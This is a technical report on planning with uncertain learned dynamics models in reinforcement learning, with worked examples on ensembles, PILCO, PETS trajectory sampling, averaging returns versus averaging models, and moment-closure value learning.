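# Planning under uncertainty about a learned dynamics model, with ensembles and posterior sampling

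## Learned dynamics models, planners and the two kinds of uncertainty

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program uses recorded experience to learn a model that predicts the effects of its actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions. It can try out thousands of courses of action on the model without moving a robot or a vehicle. The recordings never determine every detail of how the real system behaves, so several models may fit them about equally well and still disagree about an action nobody has tried. A planner can handle this disagreement by using only the best model, averaging over all of them, guarding against the worst outcome any of them predicts, or picking one at random and acting on it for a while. These choices can lead to very different plans. Using several models also takes more computation than using one, so it matters when the extra computation produces a better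 plan.

### States, actions and rollouts

A standard test problem is the cart-pole: a pole hinged to a cart that runs along a track, with a motor that pushes the cart left or right. The task is to swing the pole up and keep it balanced. The *state* is whatever one needs to know now in order to predict what comes next, which here means four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The *action* is a single number, the push. The *reward* is a score for each time step, higher when the pole is closer to upright. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

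$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, the *horizon*, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.97$, a reward 24 steps away counts for a little under half of an immediate one.

A *dynamics model* is a learned function $f_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability distribution over it. The parameters $\theta$ are, in most of this work, the weights of a neural network, and the training data are triples of state, action and next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an algorithm that much later work builds on. Its networks predict the change in state rather than the next state itself, and they receive each angle as a sine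 and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree have similar inputs. Many researchers now say "world model" instead of "dynamics model". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in reinforcement learning the narrow sense of the term is a learned transition function together with a learned predictor of reward. In this report, the uncertainty is mostly about the transitions.

To evaluate a plan, the program predicts the next state from the current state and the plan's first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the state after that, and so on to the horizon. This sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, and by the twentieth the rollout may have reached states unlike any in the training data.

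### Planning with a model, and training a policy inside it

One way to use a model is *model-predictive control* (MPC). At every time step the controller searches for a good sequence of actions, executes the first, observes what really happened, and searches again. The usual search procedure is the *cross-entropy method*, which *Bilinear World Models* (2026) sets out in its standard form:

1. Draw $N$ action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
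2. Roll each one out through the model and score it.
3. Keep the $K$ best, the "elites".
4. Reset $\mu$ and the variances to the mean and variance of the elites, and go back to step 1.

The cloud of candidates starts wide and shrinks around whatever scored well. The method needs only the scores, so the model can be a black box. A controller for a simulated lunar lander in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives an idea of the scale: it draws 384 sequences of 25 steps, keeps 48, and does this four times before each action, which comes to 38,400 single-step predictions per decision. (The lander has a short menu of discrete actions, so the procedure refits action frequencies instead of a Gaussian.)

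The refitting improves the search. Chua and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with plain random search on a simulated running robot, and the cross-entropy method earned clearly more reward. Each method tried 2,500 candidate sequences, the cross-entropy method in five rounds of 500 and random search in a single batch. Both searched in the true simulator, so model error did not affect the comparison.

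Replanning also limits the effect of bad predictions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows, so their controller executes only the first few planned actions before replanning from a new observation. A longer horizon lets the controller plan further ahead but makes it rely on the least reliable part of the rollout.

The other main use of a model is to train a *policy*, a function $\pi(a\mid s)$ that maps each state to an action or a distribution over actions. The model generates synthetic experience, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) calls these methods "Dyna-style". The Dreamer systems also train their policies in imagined rollouts, but in a compressed, learned representation of the state.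 Once training ends, the policy can run without the model. MPC does its computation at every decision, while policy training does it in advance. In both cases an optimiser searches hard for behaviour that the model scores highly, and the model's mistakes affect what it finds.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the cart's motor is noisy, the same command sometimes gives a slightly stronger push, and no amount of data will make the next state exactly predictable. This randomness in the world itself is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. If the program also has no data on fast spins of the pole, it cannot determine how friction in the hinge behaves at high speed. This uncertainty about which dynamics are true is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and data from a few fast spins would remove most of it.

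A single network can represent aleatoric uncertainty if it outputs a mean and a variance instead of one predicted state, but it cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Its variance output is also meaningless away from the training data. Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode there, so they bounded it by the range found in training.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an *ensemble* of $B$ networks. Each network has its own dataset, made by drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones, so some transitions appear more than once and others not at all. Five networks were enough in all their experiments. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ far from the data. The spread of these predictions, called the *disagreement*, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

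The law of total variance makes the split exact. For a predicted quantity $y$ at input $x$, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta,x]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\theta,x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

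The first term is the variance of the models' means, and the second is the average of the models' variances. Suppose five ensemble members predict the pole's next rate of turning as 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, each with variance 0.04. Their mean is 1.0. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average to 0.02. So the epistemic variance is 0.02, the aleatoric variance is 0.04, and the total is 0.06. With more data from this part of the state space, the epistemic variance should shrink towards zero, while the aleatoric variance should stay about the same, provided the networks have estimated the noise correctly.

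A program that explores by seeking out unpredictable outcomes will keep returning to a noisy motor, even when it can learn nothing more from it, if it uses only the total uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn as well as on the amount of nearby data. Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 7,500 random transitions of a small simulated system in which an agent that drifts past one edge lands back at the opposite one. Epistemic uncertainty peaked near that edge, where the jump makes the dynamics hard to learn, although the data were scarcest in a different corner.

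### Why an ensemble only approximates a posterior

The textbook way to express uncertainty about $\theta$ is the *posterior*, the probability of each possible model given the data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})} .$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the *prior*, the probability assigned before seeing any data, and $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ measures how well the model explains the data. The prediction is the average of all models' predictions, each weighted by that model's posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, so an ensemble replaces it with an average over a handful of networks.

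An ensemble is a crude replacement for the posterior. Training takes each network to a single local peak of the posterior over its weights, and the ensemble leaves out the region around that peak. Each member also counts equally, with weight $1/B$, whatever its posterior probability. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for climate prediction, notes that ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even as the number of members goes to infinity. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), describes a modification that brings the ensemble closer to proper Bayesian inference by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

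Ensembles remain popular because they work. Members trained from different starting points reach quite different solutions, and this variety seems to be more useful than a careful description of the region around a single solution, which is what many formally Bayesian approximations provide. For the usual measures of prediction error, the error of the averaged prediction is also never larger than the average error of the members. This modest guarantee applies to a given set of inputs, but a planner chooses its own inputs by searching for those with high predicted return.

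### Model exploitation

Suppose a learned cart-pole model wrongly predicts that, for some rare combination of speed and angle, a hard push snaps the pole upright. Someone checking the model's average error might never notice this flaw. The cross-entropy method will probably find it, because an action sequence that passes through the flaw scores very well, joins the elites, and draws the next round of candidates towards it. The controller then executes a push that does nothing useful. Choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts a high return for it is called *model exploitation*. It can happen even when the model has no systematic bias. Random errors make some plans look better than they are and others look worse, and picking the plan with the highest predicted return favours the overrated ones. A more powerful search makes this worse because it examines more candidates.

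Frauenknecht and colleagues express exploitation as a gap in return: the true return of a policy may fall short of its predicted return by up to some amount $C$. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define it by ranking instead. Write $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $\mathcal{T}$. Two transition models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

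$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi')>J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi) ,$$

so that the better choice under one is the worse choice under the other. They prove that if policies may change over time, this happens for every pair of models that do not order all policies identically, apart from the trivial case in which one of them gives every policy the same return. So a learned model that is wrong in any way that affects the ordering is exploitable somewhere. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, though. One reversed pair is enough to satisfy the definition, and the two policies may differ by a hair, or be so bad that no planner would consider either.

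Researchers often compare predicted with actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did so on a simulated two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and found only a small gap. It attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. The result is reassuring for that one task, but it doesn't show whether the model also undervalued some better plan, because the gap can only be measured for plans that are executed. It is easier to establish how much exploitation reduces returns in problems small enough to solve exactly.

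### Four ways to choose a plan

With several candidate models the planner needs a rule for combining them. Take three models, equally likely given the data, and three plans with these returns:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 9 | −3 | 5 | −3 |

Write $V_m(\pi)$ for the return of plan $\pi$ in model $m$, and $w_m$ for the posterior probability of that model, here one third each.

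| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent planning (trust model 1) | $\arg\max_\pi V_1(\pi)$ | A |
| Averaging, or marginalising | $\arg\max_\pi \sum_m w_m V_m(\pi)$ | C |
| Worst case | $\arg\max_\pi \min_m V_m(\pi)$ | B |
| Posterior sampling | draw $m$ with probability $w_m$, then $\arg\max_\pi V_m(\pi)$ | A two times in three, otherwise B |

A planner that uses only model 1 chooses A, which gains one point over C but risks a loss of 20 that only model 3 predicts. Averaging over the models leads to C, which has a smaller risk. A worst-case planner chooses B because its worst outcome is the least bad. With a continuous posterior, the sum in the averaging rule becomes an integral, $\int V_\theta(\pi)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$, which an ensemble approximates by an equally weighted sum over its members.

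Posterior sampling never chooses C, because C is not the best plan in any single model. This makes it a poor method for a one-off decision. Its expected return is two thirds of A's average plus one third of B's, or about 1.3, compared with 5 for C. It is more appealing when decisions repeat, because an agent that acts on a sampled model finds out whether that model was right and can draw the next one from a better posterior.

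If the planner knew the true model beforehand, it would take A in models 1 and 2 and B in model 3, for an average of 8. That is 3 points more than the best average it can get without knowing the model. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) use this difference, called the expected value of perfect information, to measure how much the uncertainty matters.

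The example also shows how averaging depends on the weights. Let $p$ be the probability of model 3. Plan A then averages $10-30p$, plan C averages $9-12p$, and plan B stays at 4. Averaging selects A when $p$ is below about 0.06, C when $p is between about 0.06 and 0.42, and B when $p$ is higher. An ensemble with rough weights can therefore still give the right answer over a wide range of $p$. But if no member of the ensemble resembles model 3, $p$ is effectively zero and averaging picks A, just as planning with model 1 alone would. The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the weights and picks B even if the probability of model 3 is one in a million.

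### Averaging returns is different from averaging models

One can evaluate a plan in every model and average the returns, or average the models' transition probabilities and plan in the resulting single model. These are generally different problems. Steimle and colleagues call the second the mean value problem. It is much easier to solve, and may give nearly the same answer as the first when the models are very similar.

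A two-state example from Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, shows why. A process starts in a state that pays 1 per step. At each step it stays there with probability $X$ and otherwise ends for good. Nobody knows $X$, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, but it is fixed for the whole run. The discount factor is one half. For a given $X$ the expected return is

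$$1+\tfrac{X}{2}+\tfrac{X^2}{4}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-X/2} ,$$

and averaging this over all values of $X$ gives $2\ln 2\approx 1.386$. The averaged model has $X=\tfrac12$, and its return is $1/(1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac43\approx 1.333$.

The gap comes from the later steps. Both calculations give a one-half chance of surviving one step. The chance of surviving two is $\tfrac14$ in the averaged model, but the average of $X^2$ is $\tfrac13$, because a process that has survived once probably has a high $X$ and will probably survive again. Averaging the model first removes this connection between steps. The gap can also reverse a decision. A planner that averages returns should decline a certain 1.36 in place of the process, while a planner that uses the averaged model would accept it.

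If the models agree on the transitions and differ only in their rewards, the two calculations give the same result, since the return is linear in the rewards. They also give the same result if a new $X$ is drawn independently at every step, so a planner that switches between models in the middle of a rollout may be unintentionally solving this easier problem. Benyamine and colleagues note that with independent draws the best policy can be computed efficiently by working backwards from later states to earlier ones, whereas with one fixed but unknown model the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. It is hard because a single policy has to work for all the models at once, even if each model alone would be easy to solve. With a fixed model, the best policy may also depend on the agent's whole history, because that history is evidence about which model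 is true.

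## How a planner averages over several models

Practical algorithms approximate the average over the posterior by predicting a distribution of states at each step of the rollout instead of a single state. They differ in how they represent this distribution and in whether a simulated trajectory stays with one model or switches between models. Over ten steps, switching can change the predicted spread by a factor of three.

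### PILCO and the refitted Gaussian

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, set the pattern for much of this work. The name of their algorithm stands for "probabilistic inference for learning control", and its dynamics model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. PILCO's kernel falls off smoothly with distance. Each input $x$ is a state together with an action, and each output is the resulting change in one component of the state. Given $n$ recorded changes $y$, Bayes' rule yields the posterior for a new input $x_*$ in closed form:

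$$m(x_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ holds those between the new input and the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With a single noiseless observation, a change of 1 at $x=0$, and the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$ at distance $d$, the predicted change at distance 1 is 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At distance 3 it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The mean prediction far from the data is therefore close to no change, and only the variance shows that this is a guess.

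One step ahead this is easy to use, because the current state is known. At the second step the input is itself uncertain, and pushing a Gaussian through a curved function produces a distribution that has no simple formula. PILCO computes the exact mean and covariance of that distribution and carries on with a Gaussian that has the same two moments. This operation, *moment matching*, repeats at every step:

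$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\mu_\Delta,\qquad \Sigma_{t+1}=\Sigma_t+\Sigma_\Delta+\mathrm{cov}[s_t,\Delta_t]+\mathrm{cov}[\Delta_t,s_t] .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change in state. Its covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$ includes the Gaussian process's uncertainty $v$, averaged over the possible states, and the variation of the mean prediction $m$ across those states. The planner therefore averages over models within each step, covering infinitely many functions at once without sampling.

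Since every step is a formula, the chain rule gives the derivative of the predicted cost with respect to the policy's parameters. The algorithm starts by applying random actions and recording what happens. It then repeatedly fits the Gaussian process to the data, improves the policy inside the model until the improvement stops, tries the policy on the real system for one trial, and adds the new data. On a real cart-pole, Deisenroth and Rasmussen trained a policy with 305 parameters to swing the pole up and balance it after a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. In simulation, a cart with a two-link pendulum took 60 to 90 seconds of experience, and a unicycle took about 20 trials.

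They report that every earlier method they found needed at least ten times as much experience on the cart-pole. The figures come from separate publications, and a few of those methods only balanced the pole without first swinging it up, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. The gap is still too large to attribute to these differences, particularly since the methods that skipped the swing-up had the easier task.

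### What the average does to PILCO's choices

PILCO's cost depends only on the distance $d$ from the target, as $1-\exp(-d^2/2\sigma_c^2)$, so it levels off at 1 for states far away. With $\sigma_c=1$, a state predicted with certainty to be at distance 2 has a cost of 0.86. If the prediction has the same mean but a variance of 3, the expected cost falls to 0.70, because some of the probability now lies near the target. When the predicted mean is at the target, the same variance raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.5. A planner that only minimises expected cost will therefore try uncertain behaviour while it is far from the goal and avoid it once it is close. Averaging doesn't by itself make a planner cautious, because whether the planner favours or avoids uncertainty depends on how the cost curves around the predicted state.

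Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, tested how much averaging matters on a simulated cart-pole. They ran PILCO as usual and then with only the posterior mean, discarding the variance $v$. The full version succeeded in 94.52% of cases and the mean-only version in none. They attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. Random actions almost never bring the pole near upright, so the model has to extrapolate there. Without the variance, the predicted trajectories were essentially arbitrary and stayed far from the target, in a region where the cost is flat and its gradient vanishes, so the planner had no direction in which to improve. This differs from model exploitation, in which a planner pursues a falsely high predicted return. The result is strong evidence for averaging in this algorithm, with this cost and very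 little data, but a planner that searches without gradients might not fail in the same way.

An alternative to moment matching replaces the mean function with a straight line around the centre of the state distribution. This takes less computation, but it was less reliable in tests by Deisenroth and colleagues. After 15 to 20 seconds of experience, about 95% of test runs succeeded with moment matching and about 83% with the straight line. The researchers attribute the difference to the linear version underestimating variances, which leaves the policy search stuck in poor local solutions.

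A single Gaussian also has only one peak, while the true distribution may have two. Early in training on a simulated double pendulum, sampled rollouts split into separate groups, which the Gaussian described badly. The fit improved as learning went on, because the objective penalised a wide distribution around the target and the optimiser therefore favoured policies that brought the trajectories back together. This is convenient for a task with one target state, but less so if the plan has to pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, because the refitted Gaussian puts its peak between the two routes.

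### PETS, line by line

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. According to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), the computation needed to train a full one is proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Smooth kernels are also poorly suited to abrupt events, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. PETS, the algorithm of Chua and colleagues, also averages over plausible dynamics, but it uses an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and random samples instead of the refitted Gaussian.

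Each network outputs a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next state, here with no correlations between components. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^{\top}\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, and the second penalises large variances. Suppose the state is one number and the network's mean is off by 0.2. With a predicted variance of 0.01 the loss is $4-4.61=-0.61$, with 0.04 it is $1-3.22=-2.22$, and with 1 it is $0.04+0=0.04$. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so training pushes the predicted variance towards the network's typical squared error wherever there are data. This variance represents only aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among the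 ensemble's five networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Run a random controller for one trial and store the transitions.
2. Train the five networks on everything stored so far.
3. At each time step, search for an action sequence with the cross-entropy method, which scores every candidate by steps 4 and 5.
4. For each candidate, place 20 copies of the current state, the *particles*, and move them through the sequence. At every step one ensemble member reads a particle's state and the planned action, outputs a mean and a variance, and the particle jumps to a random draw from that Gaussian.
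5. Score the candidate by its average return over the particles.
6. Execute the first action of the best sequence and store what happened. When the trial ends, return to step 2.

The average in step 5 is

$$\hat J(a_{t:t+T})=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}r(s^p_\tau,a_\tau),\qquad P=20 .$$

This sum accounts for both kinds of uncertainty, since the particles differ in their random draws and in the ensemble members that move them. If each particle keeps the same member throughout and the particles are divided evenly, each of the five members moves four of the 20. Suppose one member resembled model 3 from the earlier table of three plans, and the other four resembled models 1 and 2. Plan A would then score 4 and plan C 6.6, so the planner would choose C. A single network whose predictions differ from the others' can therefore stop the planner from choosing the risky plan, provided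 that the loss it predicts is large.

All 20 particles follow the same sequence of actions. If a particle drifts to the left, its actions don't change to correct the drift, although the real controller would replan. The score therefore somewhat underestimates plans that are easy to correct later. PILCO doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates a policy whose actions depend on the predicted state.

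The spread of the particles also affects how far ahead the planner can usefully look. On a simulated running robot, Chua and colleagues found that planning with a deterministic model performed poorly when the horizon was too long, while planning with particles still performed well. Towards the end of a long rollout, the particles are so scattered that no action changes their average reward much, so these unpredictable steps have little effect on which actions the planner chooses.

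### Five ways to carry the uncertainty forward

Step 4 leaves open which member moves which particle, and when. Chua and colleagues define five options:

- *Expectation only* (E) uses a single particle and moves it to the ensemble's average prediction at each step, which ignores uncertainty altogether.
- *Moment matching* (MM) pools the predictions of all members for all particles, fits one Gaussian to the pool, and draws the next set of particles from it. It is a sampled version of PILCO's refit.
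- *Distribution sampling* (DS) fits a separate Gaussian for each particle, using all members' predictions from that particle's state. Particles can therefore form separate groups through the noise in the world, but the disagreement between members is smoothed into a single peak at each step.
- *TS1* picks a member at random for every particle at every step.
- *TS∞* assigns each particle a member at the start and never changes it.

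"TS" stands for trajectory sampling. Moment matching fits a Gaussian, which can discard information, but Gal and colleagues had found that it could improve data efficiency. They suspected that it smooths the surface the optimiser searches and discourages plans whose outcomes split into groups. Chua and colleagues included moment matching to test this idea, along with distribution sampling, a milder form of moment matching.

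### A drift of one unit per step

The differences are easiest to see in an example without noise. An object sits at position 0, and the plan is to leave it alone. The ensemble has two deterministic models, which the data so far support equally. One predicts that the object drifts by +1 per step, and the other predicts that it drifts by −1.

After ten steps under TS∞, half the particles are at +10 and half are at −10, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. Under TS1, each particle moves +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step, so its position is a random walk. The ten steps are independent and each has variance 1, so the total variance is 10 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$. The other methods give the following results.

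| Method | Positions after 10 steps | Standard deviation | Average squared distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MM | one Gaussian around 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| DS | random walk with Gaussian steps | 3.2 | 10 |
| TS1 | random walk with steps of ±1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| TS∞ | +10 or −10 | 10 | 100 |

In general, an unknown constant drift of typical size $\sigma$ produces a spread of $n\sigma$ after $n$ steps, and redrawing it at every step reduces this to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so the understatement grows with the length of the rollout. Every method predicts a mean position of 0, so all of them would give the same expected reward if reward were proportional to position. The difference appears when the reward curves or drops suddenly. If the cost is the squared distance from the start, TS1 predicts a tenth of what TS∞ predicts. With a wall at +8, TS∞ predicts a collision in half the rollouts.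 TS1 predicts one in about 1.2%, since only 12 of the 1,024 possible coin sequences reach +8 within ten steps. A planner that uses TS1 would probably leave the object where it is, even though one of its two models predicts that the object will certainly hit the wall.

TS1 also adds noise that is in neither model. Both members are deterministic and move the object in a straight line, but almost every TS1 particle zigzags. Only two of the 1,024 sequences give a trajectory that either member could generate on its own. The extra noise may even make TS1 overstate the final spread. Suppose one member's errors alternate between +1 and −1, and the other's alternate the opposite way. Under TS∞ the errors cancel and every particle is back at 0 after ten steps, but under TS1 the standard deviation is still 3.2.

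Averaging returns across models differs from averaging the models themselves. Drawing a new ensemble member at each step is equivalent to simulating a single model whose transition probabilities are the ensemble's average. If the dynamics are fixed but unknown, the planner should average the returns expected under each model, and TS∞ estimates that average by keeping the same member for a whole rollout.

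TS∞ also lets the program separate the two kinds of uncertainty at the end of a rollout. If each member in the drift example adds its own random noise of variance 1 per step, then after ten steps, particles that share a member have a variance of 10 around their common mean. This is the aleatoric part. The two means are +10 and −10, so their variance is 100, which is the epistemic part, and the total is 110. Under TS1 the total is 20, half of it epistemic, but the program can't separate the two parts from the particles' positions.

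The gap may matter less in practice than in the example. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of propagation method changed final returns only slightly, far less than the choice of model did. This is probably because the controller replans after every step, so it observes a persistent drift long before ten steps have passed. The gap matters more when a policy has to run for a long time without replanning, or when a single mistake is irreversible.

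### The same problem in Gaussian processes

PILCO makes the same assumption as TS1. At each step it adds the Gaussian process's uncertainty as if it were new, although the same unknown function governs every step. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, but add that moment matching usually errs towards caution and that PILCO's predictions in simulation were mostly not overconfident. In the drift example, however, moment matching adds nothing to the spread, so it can't be relied on to make up the difference. Deisenroth and colleagues trace the treatment of model uncertainty as noise to work by Schneider in 1997. They also cite a 2001 paper on helicopter control in which Bagnell and Schneider instead sampled the model's parameters from the posterior, which preserves the correlation over time.

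Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, analysed the error with systems close to the drift example. One of them is

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is ordinary noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset. They simulated 20,000 trajectories with $\theta$ held constant in each, then as many with a new $\theta$ at every step, and the constant offset gave a much wider spread. The factor 0.95 pulls the state back towards zero, so the spread doesn't grow for ever. In the long run a constant offset of typical size $\sigma$ contributes a standard deviation of $\sigma/0.05=20\sigma$, while a redrawn offset contributes $\sigma/\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx3.2\sigma$. Even in a stable system, then, the usual shortcut can understate this part of the uncertainty by a factor of six.

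Their comparison also shows that the shortcut is harmless when the kernel has a very short reach, because errors at successive states are then almost unrelated and behave like fresh noise. With a long reach, errors at neighbouring states are nearly identical and act like a constant offset. The predicted mean and variance at a single input can't distinguish the two cases, because both kernels give the same values there. TS∞ doesn't require choosing a reach, because each of its members is a complete function, and the network itself determines how similar the errors at two states are.

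To get the same effect from a Gaussian process, Hewing and colleagues draw the next state at random, add that imagined transition to the data, and draw the following state from the updated posterior. This keeps each trajectory consistent with one function. The method is exact, but its computation grows with the cube of the rollout's length. A faster method draws an approximate function once and uses it for the whole rollout. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* explains that sines and cosines of random frequencies can approximate many common kernels. The Gaussian process then becomes a weighted sum of waves with uncertain weights, and one draw of the weights gives a complete function. In Hewing and colleagues' examples, draws built from ten random waves were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact method, though they expect complex applications to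 need hundreds or thousands of waves.

They also propose a formula that tracks the correlations between steps without sampling. It was almost perfect for the unknown offset but clearly wrong when the uncertain quantity multiplied the state. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) also conclude that earlier work on uncertainty propagation makes an incorrect independence assumption, and they extend the analysis to continuous-time models.

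### Taking the noise out of the rollout

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) argue in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that carrying aleatoric noise through many steps inflates the predicted variance and harms control. Their variant of PETS, DPETS, filters this noise out of the particles and propagates only the epistemic uncertainty. It draws its models from an ensemble and from *dropout*, which switches off a random subset of a network's units so that each subset gives a slightly different model. Dropout's estimates can vary a lot from draw to draw, so DPETS fixes a pool of subsets at the start of each episode and samples from that pool. It also trains the networks on both one-step and two-step predictions to reduce errors that would accumulate in a rollout.

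Whether the filter is right depends on where the noise comes from. Huang and colleagues have in mind outside disturbances unrelated to the system's own dynamics. If the noise is only in the sensors, a rollout that includes it simulates motion that won't happen. But if the motor pushes unevenly, the filtered rollout leaves out a real risk, and a plan that passes close to an edge will look safer than it is. Infoprop, a later rollout method, also separates the two kinds of uncertainty during the rollout.

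### Moment closure: an average without samples

Sampling takes computing time and also adds error to the estimated returns. If a candidate's return varies between particles with a standard deviation of 10, the average over 20 particles has a standard error of about 2.2. If 500 candidates were all equally good and had independent errors of this size, the best-looking one would score nearly 7 points above its true value by luck alone. The search therefore favors candidates whose returns are overestimated because of sampling error, just as it favors those overestimated because of model error.

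Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, remove the samples. Their method, MoCA, does not roll out whole plans. It learns a *value function* $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and an *action-value function* $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting well from then on. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target, the *Bellman backup*:

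$$y=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The expectation is over the uncertain next state $s'$, and the maximum inside it normally makes exact calculation impossible. MoCA avoids this problem in three steps.

The first is to give $Q$ a shape whose maximum is known in advance. At each state, $Q$ is an upside-down parabola in the action with its peak at $\tilde\mu(s)$:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)-\tfrac12\,(a-\tilde\mu(s))^{\top}P(s)\,(a-\tilde\mu(s)) .$$

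The highest value over all actions is then $V(s)$, so the target becomes $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. A correction term keeps this true when actions have limits. The parabola restricts only how $Q$ varies with the action. $V$, $\tilde\mu$ and $P$ can still depend on the state in complicated ways.

Next, MoCA merges the ensemble's predictions into one Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the members' means, and its covariance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variance.

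The last move is to build $V$ from Gaussian-shaped bumps at fixed places, so that training adjusts only their heights. For one bump of width $\ell$ centred at $c$, and a one-dimensional next state with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected height is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(s'-c)^2/2\ell^2}\right]=\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+\sigma^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-c)^2}{2(\ell^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

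Uncertainty lowers and widens the bump. PILCO's cost is one minus such a bump, and with $\ell=1$ and $\sigma^2=3$ the formula gives the expected costs of 0.70 and 0.5 quoted earlier. "Moment closure" refers to this match between the two shapes, which means the calculation needs only the mean and variance of the next state.

Sharma and Precup tested the method on a simulated pendulum swing-up with Gaussian noise added to the observations. They compared the formula with versions of the same algorithm that estimated the expectation from 4 or 16 samples, and with one that used only the predicted mean. Over ten training runs, the version using the formula learned fastest and reached the highest return. Sixteen samples did better than four but stayed well below the formula, and the mean-only version did much worse. The comparison with 4 and 16 samples is well controlled and supports the argument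 about sampling error. The mean-only result is weaker evidence about averaging over models, because that version ignores both the noise variance and the models' disagreement, and the test deliberately added noise.

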